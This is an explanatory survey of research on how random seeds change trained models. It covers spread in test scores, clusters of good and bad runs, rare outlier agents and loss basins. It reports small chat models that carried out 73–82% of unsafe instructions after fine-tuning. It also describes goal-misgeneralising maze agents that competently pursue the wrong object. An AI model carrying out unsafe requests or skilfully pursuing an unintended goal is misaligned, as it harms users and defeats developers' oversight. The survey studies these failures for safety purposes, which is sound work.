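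For comparison, Ginjala and colleagues also varied how heavily the system compresses the audio. Over a 2.7-fold range of compression, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For the gaps by age and gender, compression explained about 90%. A smaller check, using three seeds of an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, found a spread of 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The effect is therefore not limited to the smaller model, though both belong to the same family.

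Researchers have reached conflicting answers about which source of chance matters most, with some finding a larger effect from initial weights and others from data order. Keller Jordan offers an explanation in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained image classifiers and varied one source at a time. In short runs, each source contributed part of the spread in test accuracy. With four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.45 points when he varied every source and 0.38 when he varied only the initial weights. With 64 passes, any one source produced almost the whole spread, and the same two figures were 0.160 and 0.158.

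Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of a 128-pass training run and changed nothing else. The resulting model disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two models trained with different seeds. Small differences grow during training until it no longer matters how they began. A developer who fixes the data order but lets the initial weights vary should therefore expect about as much variation between models as if both varied, at least in runs this long.

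### Harmful answers after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to the harms that safety cases are about than transcription errors or grammar. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new data are harmless. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave every model 440 unsafe instructions and used another language model to judge how many it carried out.

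The most extreme case was the Llama model after four passes through Dolly. It carried out 73% of unsafe instructions with one seed and 82% with another, although the recipe was otherwise identical.

Part of this gap may be noise. The figures appear to come from a test in which word choice was partly random, so the same model would have scored differently if tested again. With 440 instructions, this randomness could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, and the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by less than 0.05. The gap of 0.09 is larger, but it was also the widest of about twenty cases. Fraser and colleagues also ran the test without random word choice, so that any difference had to come from the seed, and the scores still varied somewhat.

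In every combination of model and data, fine-tuning made the model substantially more willing to carry out unsafe instructions. This shared effect was more worrying than the differences between runs. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that the content or format of the new answers caused most of the increase. Because the typical run is already bad, testing one or two models would have been enough to reveal the problem. The seed matters more when comparing two remedies, since a 0.05 reduction in the score from a single run could easily be luck.

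Like the BERT, image and speech studies, this one varied only the randomness in fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their models would have differed even more if they had also repeated BERT's pretraining. That is much more expensive, but some groups have done it for smaller language models. MultiBERTs (Sellam and colleagues, 2022) is a set of BERT models from repeated pretraining, and PolyPythias (van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) covers fifty pretraining runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that a model's pretraining run affects which harmful requests it refuses more than its pretraining data does, although the data strongly affect how often it refuses. A developer who repeats only fine-tuning therefore sees only part of the variation that training can produce.

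### Why ordinary scores hardly vary

In some much larger experiments, the seed seems to matter very little. They use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and each run takes less than about a minute, so thousands of repetitions are practical.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a classifier with 10,000 different seeds and obtained test accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, a range of 1.82 points. The standard deviation was 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation would span about 1.8 points on average. The best and worst seeds therefore look like the ordinary ends of a bell curve, although Picard described them as "black swans" and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

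Jordan tested whether the random seeds that scored highest really produced better networks. He trained 60,000 networks for 64 passes each and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, and the single best network was no better than average. A developer who retrained many times and kept the highest scorer would have seen no improvement on new images.

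The networks made their errors almost independently. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, and another by 60.7%. If these successes were independent, 22.0% of the networks would have classified both images correctly, and 21.8% did. A network's test score is therefore like the number of heads from tossing 10,000 coins with different biases, so some networks score higher than others by chance without being better.

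If eᵢ is the fraction of runs that misclassify image i, and the errors are independent, then the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

For Jordan's long runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and he measured 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of true accuracy of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, so by this measure the runs are almost equally good.

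Jordan also showed that some test-set noise is unavoidable when a recipe is calibrated. In a calibrated recipe, if 30% of runs label each picture in a group "cat", about 30% of those pictures really are cats, and the same holds for other classes and percentages. For a two-class problem, the variance of the test error is then roughly the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With a 10% error rate and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is about 0.22 points. This formula fitted 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10 very closely. A developer can use it to estimate from a single run how much of a difference between two ordinary test scores might be noise.

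It may seem hard to reconcile these results with the BERT experiment, but Jordan's mathematics explains how both can be true. He proves that the variance in true error equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen inputs:

Var(true error) = average over pairs (x, x′) of Cov(error on x, error on x′)

Mistakes on different ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures are almost unrelated, so the covariances average out near zero. But subject-object swaps all depend on the same rule. A model that relies on word overlap will get nearly all of them wrong, while one that uses word order will get many of them right. Because the errors rise and fall together, the differences between runs don't average out however large the test is. McCoy and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 17 points, whereas independent errors would have produced at most 5, even on a test with only 100 swaps.

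Such a difference barely changes scores on the ordinary test because the relevant inputs are rare in it. If swaps made up one in a thousand of the ordinary sentence pairs, two models that differ by 66 points on swaps would differ by less than 0.07 points on the whole test, far too little to notice among the other errors. These inputs are also rare in the training data, so training does little to favour the right rule.

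Jordan found a milder version of this effect himself. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five sets of images:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set (familiar) | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (meant to match the original) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet (shifted) | 0.179 points |
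| ImageNet-R (shifted) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (shifted) | 0.257 points |

The networks varied several times as much on the shifted sets, though still much less than the BERT models did on swaps. Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce a large spread. The size of the spread probably depends on whether one choice that the training data left open determines the answers to many of those inputs.

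Accuracy on one unfamiliar set also did little to predict accuracy on another. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both contain many sketch-like images, and accuracy on one explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on the other. For every other pair of sets, the figure was under 1%. Test-set noise would hide some of any real correlation, but the result still suggests that a few stress tests may not be able to stand in for all the others. In the same-different study, however, the bad runs did badly on all three unfamiliar sets.

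In one more exception, even ordinary accuracy varies a great deal. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large. With BERT-Large, a seed that did well on one set of examples tended to do well on another. This supports the strategy Dodge and colleagues used in 2020 of fine-tuning BERT-Large many times and keeping the best result. Jordan concludes that the same strategy with BERT-Base would only fit the noise in the validation set.

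For safety, BERT-Large's failures are easier to deal with because a developer can see them in the ordinary score and discard the model. The 100 models in McCoy and colleagues' experiment all used BERT-Base, which looks like the stable version on familiar data, and their differences appeared only in tests on HANS.

### What narrows the spread

Changes to a recipe can make its runs more alike, but simple ones such as adding data don't always work. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training set from 460 to 960 hours and made it more varied, the number of fairness measures on which the seed had a larger effect than audio compression fell from 23 to 6 out of 30. But going from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech had widened the spread between runs. Training for three passes instead of one also widened it, without changing the ordinary error rate. The variety of the data may therefore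 matter more than the amount, though the study had too few runs to separate the two with confidence.

Jordan's experiments on familiar pictures suggest something similar. He trained networks without random image alterations, and others with them but on only a fifth of the data. Both recipes reached about 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without the alterations. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test scores only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised his estimate of the variance in true accuracy fivefold.

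McCoy and colleagues propose two more direct remedies. Developers could build stronger assumptions into the network to narrow the range of rules it might learn, or they could add training examples on which the competing rules give different answers. For BERT, this might mean adding enough subject-object swaps that the overlap shortcut causes many errors during training. D'Amour and colleagues are optimistic that such measures need not reduce ordinary accuracy, since the recipe can already produce well-behaved models that score as highly as the others. Both remedies require the developer to know which rules are competing.

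## Clusters and rare outliers among training runs

The range or standard deviation of scores measures how much runs of the same training recipe differ, but not how many of them are bad. Scores may vary smoothly around a typical value, fall into two separate groups, or agree almost perfectly except for one outlier. Distinguishing these patterns can take hundreds of runs, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

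### An average that no run matches

Suppose that a share π of a recipe's runs learn the intended rule and score μ₁ on average on some unfamiliar test, while the other runs learn a different rule and average μ₂. Statisticians call this a mixture distribution. Its mean is

mean = π × μ₁ + (1 − π) × μ₂

With π = 0.7, μ₁ = 100% and μ₂ = 0%, the mean is 70%, although no run scores near 70%. The recipe produces excellent models and useless ones, but a developer who saw only the mean might think it produces mediocre ones. The median is also misleading, because it is 100% even though 30% of runs fail.

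The mean also doesn't show how a recipe improves. The mean could rise from 40% to 60% because every run gained 20 points, or because the share of perfect runs rose from 40% to 60%. In the second case, 40% of runs still fail completely.

When bad runs are rare, the standard deviation can be just as misleading. Suppose two training recipes both average 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the first recipe's scores follow a bell curve, the chance of a run below 76% is less than 1 in 10^20. With the second recipe, 99% of runs score about 95.2% and 1% score about 75.1%, so it is the only one of the two with bad runs that a developer needs to worry about.

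Without knowing the shape, the best general limit comes from Cantelli's inequality. It gives the largest possible probability of a score at least d points below the mean when the standard deviation is σ:

Pr[score ≤ mean − d] ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²)

Here σ = 2 and d = 19.9, so the limit is 1%, exactly the share of bad runs in the second recipe. To justify a lower limit, a developer has to assume a shape for the distribution or find evidence for one. The scores of Picard's 10,000 image classifiers roughly followed a bell curve, but he tested them only on pictures similar to their training data.

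### Clusters in addition and counting

Researchers disagree about why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Some think each ability requires a certain model size, and others think the jumps come from crude scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that chance explains many of the jumps. Researchers usually train one model at each size. If the runs at each size fall into two clusters, a curve drawn through single runs will jump wherever one run lands in the failing cluster and the next lands in the successful one.

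To look for clusters, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 200 seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The counting task was to list every integer from one number to another, with lists of up to 30 integers in training and 60 in the test.

The smallest addition models all failed on the longer sums. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (a head picks out which earlier symbols to use), the runs split abruptly into a low-scoring and a high-scoring cluster. As the networks grew further, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs generally rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once the high-scoring cluster became the larger one.

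The scoring might have created these clusters. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was right, which exaggerates small differences between models. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each of 40 digits right, it gets the whole sum right only 13% of the time. At 99% per digit, it gets the whole sum right 67% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a smoother measure. When a model gives the correct next symbol a probability q, its loss on that symbol is −ln q, which changes gradually with q. They took the largest loss on any symbol in each sum and averaged these values over all the sums. The runs still formed two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the clustering.

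Clusters like these can reflect different algorithms inside the models. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. They kept the data order fixed and varied only the initial weights. The trained models sorted such lists perfectly, but when the researchers disabled the second attention layer, some models kept sorting perfectly while the rest failed almost completely. Only the models that relied on both layers could sort much longer lists.

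The models that used only one attention layer also failed to sort short lists of shuffled consecutive numbers, such as 8, 6, 9, 7. Random lists hardly ever consist only of consecutive numbers, so an ordinary test would almost certainly miss this fault.

Gatmiry and colleagues could steer runs towards one algorithm or the other by changing the scale of the initial weights in each layer, so a developer can sometimes change π directly. But they found no general rule about which kind of solution is better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the models that relied on one attention layer did better on long lists.

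### A language model with its upper layers reset

Zhao and colleagues also looked for clusters in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. Pretraining it dozens of times would have taken too much compute, so they replaced the weights of the finished model's final attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

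| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Scores of the 80 runs on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

A model that guessed among the four options would score 25%. A score near 0% means the model did not give a valid answer, so the two clusters mostly separate models that had learned the answer format from models that had not. "Success" here is a low standard, and even the successful runs did not recover everything the original model knew.

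The clusters at 10% were also visible in the loss, and a distribution with a single peak was very unlikely to produce them (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss showed clusters even among models that all scored near zero. The overall training loss, however, had one smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a developer who watched only that number would not have known that the recipe produced two kinds of model.

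Resetting the upper layers differs from a fresh pretraining run because all 80 runs started with the same lower layers, so the experiment leaves out any variation that arises there during pretraining. It might also exaggerate the split, because the reset destroyed a skill the model already had and the model then got limited data to recover it. The experiment is good evidence that training runs of a real language model can fall into clusters under some conditions, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

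### Abilities that arrive at random times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided this problem by studying models that other researchers had pretrained from scratch. The Pythia collection includes ten runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with copies of each model saved at many points in training.

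In one test, Baherwani and colleagues gave the models the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and checked whether they predicted 9 next. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs succeeded.

When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave to the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. At the same time as the jump, several attention heads began to attend to the earlier copy of the sequence. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked.

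Random timing could explain how one learning process produces two clusters. If a run makes the jump at a random time t and training stops at time T, then the share of successful runs is

π = Pr[t ≤ T]

Runs that have not jumped by time T look like complete failures, although some of them might have succeeded with more training. Larger models tend to jump earlier, so more of them jump before T. The sorting models, by contrast, had already reached almost zero loss with one algorithm or the other, so longer training on the same kind of data would probably not have led them all to use the same one.

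The sample at the larger sizes is too small to rule out occasional failures. If one run in ten failed on average, a sample of ten would still contain no failures about 35% of the time. The result is also limited to fairly elementary abilities and to models with fewer than a billion weights, as Baherwani and colleagues point out.

### One agent in 512

A cluster is easy to see in a hundred runs because many of the runs fall in it, but a fault that occurs once in several hundred runs is much harder to catch. One of the few studies large enough to find such faults grew out of an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

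Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to steer a mouse through mazes, rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 tests, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there. If the designers had wanted an agent that seeks lines, this would be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in an unfamiliar setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use all its skill to reach a bad outcome. They reported that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

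Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They noticed that the agent saw the maze at such low resolution that the red line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler five-by-five maze with pure-coloured objects and no dead ends. A training run took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

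The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed between runs. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, recording which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, compared with about 96 for one moving at random. Even an agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

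Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most of the agents remained competent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agents detect colour. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and the reward favours neither. An agent that relies on the green channel detects a green line just as it detected the yellow line in training, while one that relies on the red channel barely detects the green line and so heads for the gem. An apparent preference for shape or colour may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

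By this account, a red line should have divided the agents too, but it did not. The researchers suspected that this was because the colours of the textured backgrounds were unevenly spread across the channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike. The explanation is still incomplete, because an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. In another experiment, 100 agents trained on a red line, which is visible in just one channel. The researchers expected these agents to agree, and could not explain why about half later preferred a yellow line to a red gem while the other half preferred the gem.

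To look for outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so there are more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results with sorting, clustering and outlier-detection tools. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another outlier, Agent-2875, did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

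Agent-439's preference is very unlikely to be a measurement error, because with 1,000 mazes per test, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. But "1 in 512" is a poor estimate of how often such agents occur, because the researchers searched many measures and decided afterwards which results were unusual. They took 22 measurements of each agent, or 11,264 in total. If each measurement had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being extreme, about two would be extreme on average. To estimate how often agents like Agent-439 occur, the researchers would have to define them in advance and then train a new set of agents.

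However, a developer has many possible faults to worry about, and a run may be much more likely to have at least one of them than to have any particular one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten unusual agents among the 512 and dismiss one as a likely statistical artefact. The other nine are nearly 2% of the total, which shows how individually rare oddities can add up. These agents were unusual rather than harmful, though, and some were less extreme than others.

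The seed in this study changed the training mazes as well as the initial weights. Agent-439 may have had unlucky initial weights, an unlucky set of mazes, or an unlucky combination of the two. If a developer generates new mazes for every run, both are part of the recipe's randomness. All 100 models in the BERT experiment trained on the same examples, so the maze agents had an extra reason to differ.

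### A recipe whose good runs are the rare ones

In a more recent study, the outliers were the models that generalized. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate a new kind of angle. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

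At the end of pretraining, the models' losses all lay within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, the median model got 89% of new questions right when the cities came from a single group. On the mixed questions, the models' scores ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 runs, 216 scored in the range the researchers treated as failure, 47 were borderline, and only 15 scored 30% or more. A random sample of ten runs would include none of those 15 more than half the time.

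The pretraining loss did little to identify the good models, since only two of the 15 were among the 27 runs with the lowest loss. Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with a different data order, or how well its data order would do with different initial weights. A developer therefore could not expect another success from reusing the initial weights of a good run.

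### What architecture, data and size change

Architecture can determine whether training runs agree. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "my walrus can giggle", a network only has to move "can" to the front. It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the main verb's auxiliary. These two rules produce different questions for "my walrus that will eat can giggle", where the first auxiliary is "will" but the correct question begins with "can". The training data included statements like this for the networks to copy, but never the matching questions.

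The researchers trained 1,200 recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They used six architectures and two small artificial languages, with 100 sets of initial weights for each combination. The architectures used three types of memory unit, called SRN, GRU and LSTM, with or without attention. All except the plain SRN got more than 94% of familiar sentences exactly right on average. On the unfamiliar questions, the researchers checked which auxiliary came first:

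| Architecture | Behaviour on the unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| GRU with attention | Strong preference for the correct auxiliary, but runs varied |
| GRU without attention | First auxiliary in the sentence nearly 100% of the time |
| LSTM, with or without attention | First auxiliary nearly 100% of the time in most runs |
| SRN, with or without attention | Little preference, and often an auxiliary that was not in the sentence |

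The GRU without attention was almost always wrong, and its results varied so little between runs that one run would have been enough to discover the fault. The LSTM with attention was harder to judge from a small sample, since most runs had low accuracy and one was nearly perfect.

Changing the data also helped, but results still varied between runs. In one of the two languages, the auxiliary had to agree with its subject in number, as in "the walrus does" and "the walruses do", which gave the networks an extra clue to the grammar. All six architectures chose the correct auxiliary more often in that language.

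Zhao and colleagues later trained transformers on the same task, using 80 seeds for each recipe. They varied the share of copied statements that contained a clause in the middle, as in the walrus example, because such statements encourage the grammatical rule. When this share was 10%, some runs scored 0% on the unfamiliar questions while others scored between 80% and 100%. Raising the share made the grammatical rule more likely, but some runs still followed the wrong rule when every copied statement had such a clause.

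Training examples on which two rules give different answers seem to work better than indirect clues. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. They measured how often agents missed the coin, but did too few runs to establish whether a rare agent would still ignore it.

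Larger language models tend to agree more on average. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five Pythia runs at each of the five sizes. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If one run gives token s a probability p(s) and another run gives it q(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much their predictions differ:

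KL = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s) / q(s))

The sum covers all possible tokens and is zero when the two runs make identical predictions. Early in training, the runs grew further apart for a period. Runs of the larger models then slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended up about as different from each other as they had been before training. Runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start.

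An average over pairs of runs is a poor way to detect an outlier. If one run in 100 behaves strangely, only 2% of the pairs include it, so the average hardly changes.

### Whether scale removes the problem

Some of these results suggest that bad runs will disappear in larger models. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, the smaller Qwen model's runs split into two clusters, but all runs of a version with three times as many weights scored around 25% or above. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the average benchmark scores of three runs of a still larger model, with 3 billion weights, differed by only 0.5 points. Typical performance seems fairly stable, but three runs are too few to rule out a rare fault, and averaging many benchmarks can hide a large difference on one of them.

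In other experiments, however, larger networks trained less reliably. In the question task, three-layer transformers formed a single group at around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer transformers scored 100% but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues think that the smaller networks could not apply either rule systematically, and that the larger ones could, but which rule they applied depended on chance. In the counting task, making four-layer networks wider reduced the share of successful runs over a certain range of widths, even though the successful runs kept improving.

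Larger language models also show signs of instability. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared benchmark scores across the Pythia runs and found only two outliers, both at 410 million weights, the largest size in the collection. All ten runs of that size, including the outliers, had learned the number sequence, so learning one ability did not guarantee normal results on others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Their scores varied greatly on many benchmarks, but a standard measure of how well they predicted text was fairly stable.

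The clearest example comes from a much larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. All three runs always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of responses without the requested answer line varied from 3% to 41%. This was fine-tuning, not pretraining, and the model activates only part of its network for each input, which may increase the variation. Still, the model's size alone did not make the training recipe reliable.

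An ability that nearly every run has learned tells us little about an ability that models are only beginning to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds of learning any ability by 100, and that ability B needs a model 100 times larger than ability A does:

| Weights | Runs that learn A | Runs that learn B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 99% | 1% |
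| 100 billion | 99.99% | 50% |

At 10 billion weights, nearly every run would have ability A, and one in a hundred would already have ability B. If B were dangerous, those rare runs would be the bad ones. A developer who saw A in nearly every run might conclude that training had become predictable, and one who trained a single model at each size would probably not see B until it was common. Similarly, in the addition experiment, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most runs did.

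Scale may help even less when all the runs learn but learn to do different things. Agent-439, for example, was good at finding its way through mazes, so more skill would only have helped it reach the white gem faster.

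## When runs part ways during training, and how early a bad one shows

Runs that end in different clusters must separate at some point during training. If developers knew when this happens and could recognise a bad run at that point, they would not have to wait for the finished model and hope that a test exposes the fault. In small networks, the weights of two runs can head towards different solutions almost as soon as training starts, but their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may not differ until much later.

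### Nudging a run at a chosen moment

Jordan found that changing one weight by 0.1% at the start of training produced a model about as different as one trained from another seed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied how this sensitivity changes as training goes on. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network up to step t.
2. Copy it and make a small random change to the copy's weights.
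3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same image alterations and the same arithmetic.
4. Measure how much the two finished models differ.

Nothing else varies, so the change in step 2 must cause any difference at the end. Small changes happen all the time in ordinary training, even with a fixed seed, because of the GPU rounding that Summers and Dinneen measured.

Kwok and colleagues measured each change relative to the size of the network's random starting weights. They mainly trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 pictures. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% sent the two copies to clearly different solutions, and altering a single weight was enough. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% still separated the copies.

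The direction of the change also came to matter as training went on. The researchers tried both random noise in all directions and an extra training step on newly drawn examples. At the start, both separated the copies. Later, the network resisted random noise better than the extra step, so a test with random noise alone would make a run look more settled than it is.

Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate all made training less sensitive to tiny changes. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, made it more sensitive. Even when Kwok and colleagues combined a wide, shallow network with a slow initial increase in the learning rate, tiny changes at the beginning of training still separated the copies.

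### Loss barriers

To find out whether two models lie in the same basin, researchers can mix their weights. If the models have weights w₁ and w₂, then αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂ is a point on the straight line between them, where α runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a steady change from one model's loss to the other's:

barrier = max over α of [L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂)]

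Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is L(w) = (w² − 1)². The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, so two runs could end at different points with equally good results. Halfway between these points, at w = 0, the loss is 1, so the barrier between them is 1.

In these experiments, two models share a basin only if the loss barely rises along the straight line between their weights. A definition that allowed any low-loss path could put nearly every model in one basin, because curved low-loss paths may connect most or all good solutions.

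A barrier can also appear between two models that do exactly the same thing. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. Take a network with two neurons and the output

max(0, ax) + max(0, bx)

With a = 1 and b = −1, the output is |x|. Swapping the neurons gives a = −1 and b = 1, and the output is still |x|. But halfway between these two models, a and b are both zero, and the network outputs 0 for every x. If the task is to calculate |x|, there is a barrier between the two models even though their outputs are always the same.

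Kwok and colleagues checked for this by reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's. The barriers did not fall. This doesn't prove that the copies differed in substance, because the matching method doesn't always find the best order. However, the networks' internal outputs also differed more where the barriers were higher, according to a measure that ignores the order of the neurons. This suggests that the copies had probably learned to process images differently.

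### When ordinary randomness stops changing the basin

Kwok and colleagues adapted their method from a branching experiment that Frankle and colleagues published in 2020. The researchers train a network to step k, copy it, and finish training each copy with its own random batches and image alterations. If the finished copies have a barrier between them, the researchers branch again from a later step. The earliest k with almost no barrier is the point after which ordinary randomness no longer moves a run to another basin. For the image classifiers in this research, that point came after the first few passes through the data.

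Branches taken after that point are a poor substitute for new runs. They take less compute because they share the early training, but they all end up in the same basin. If the original run landed in a bad basin by chance, most of its branches will probably be bad too.

Two models in the same basin can still behave differently. Kwok and colleagues found differences in the internal outputs of models with no barrier between them, probably because such models can disagree on individual examples. Researchers calculate the barrier from average loss on familiar data, so, like an ordinary test score, it can miss differences that affect only rare inputs.

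Fine-tuning usually begins from weights that have already settled, but runs can still end up in different basins. Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining made ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, less sensitive, but language models did not follow the same pattern. When they fine-tuned BERT from copies saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the most heavily pretrained copy produced the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a newer language model, more sensitive when they fine-tuned it on maths problems. In a conference poster on the same work, Altıntaş and colleagues report that extra pretraining made an image transformer about ten times less stable. They suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they have not tested this explanation.

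### Separate basins for separate shortcuts

A barrier matters for safety only if models on either side of it behave differently. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues. They took the five best and five worst models on HANS's word-overlap category and measured the loss on familiar sentence pairs along the lines between them. They found little or no barrier between models in the same group, but there tended to be a clear one between models from different groups.

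To sort all 100 models, Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure called the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss along a line goes from 0.5 down to 0.2, up to 0.45, down to 0.2 and back up to 0.5. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above 0.5, but the convexity gap is 0.25, the height of the hump between the two low points.

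Grouping the models by this gap gave one basin with 88 models and another with 12. Their average accuracy was almost the same on familiar pairs (84.4% and 83.9%), but on the word-overlap category the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. Gaps calculated from the training data alone were also strongly related to word-overlap accuracy, so a developer could look for such groups without building a special test.

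A developer who rejected only the models in the smaller basin would probably still miss some equally bad ones in the larger basin. All 12 models in the smaller basin scored below about 16% on the word-overlap category. Scores in the larger basin had a standard deviation of 11 points, and if they followed a bell curve, eight or nine of its 88 models would also fall below 16%.

Models in the larger basin were also flawed. They tended to treat a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it, but "If the judge resigned, the lawyer celebrated" doesn't imply "The judge resigned". Models in the smaller basin did better on such sentences, apparently because they made little use of grammar. Which basin is worse depends on which fault the developer cares about.

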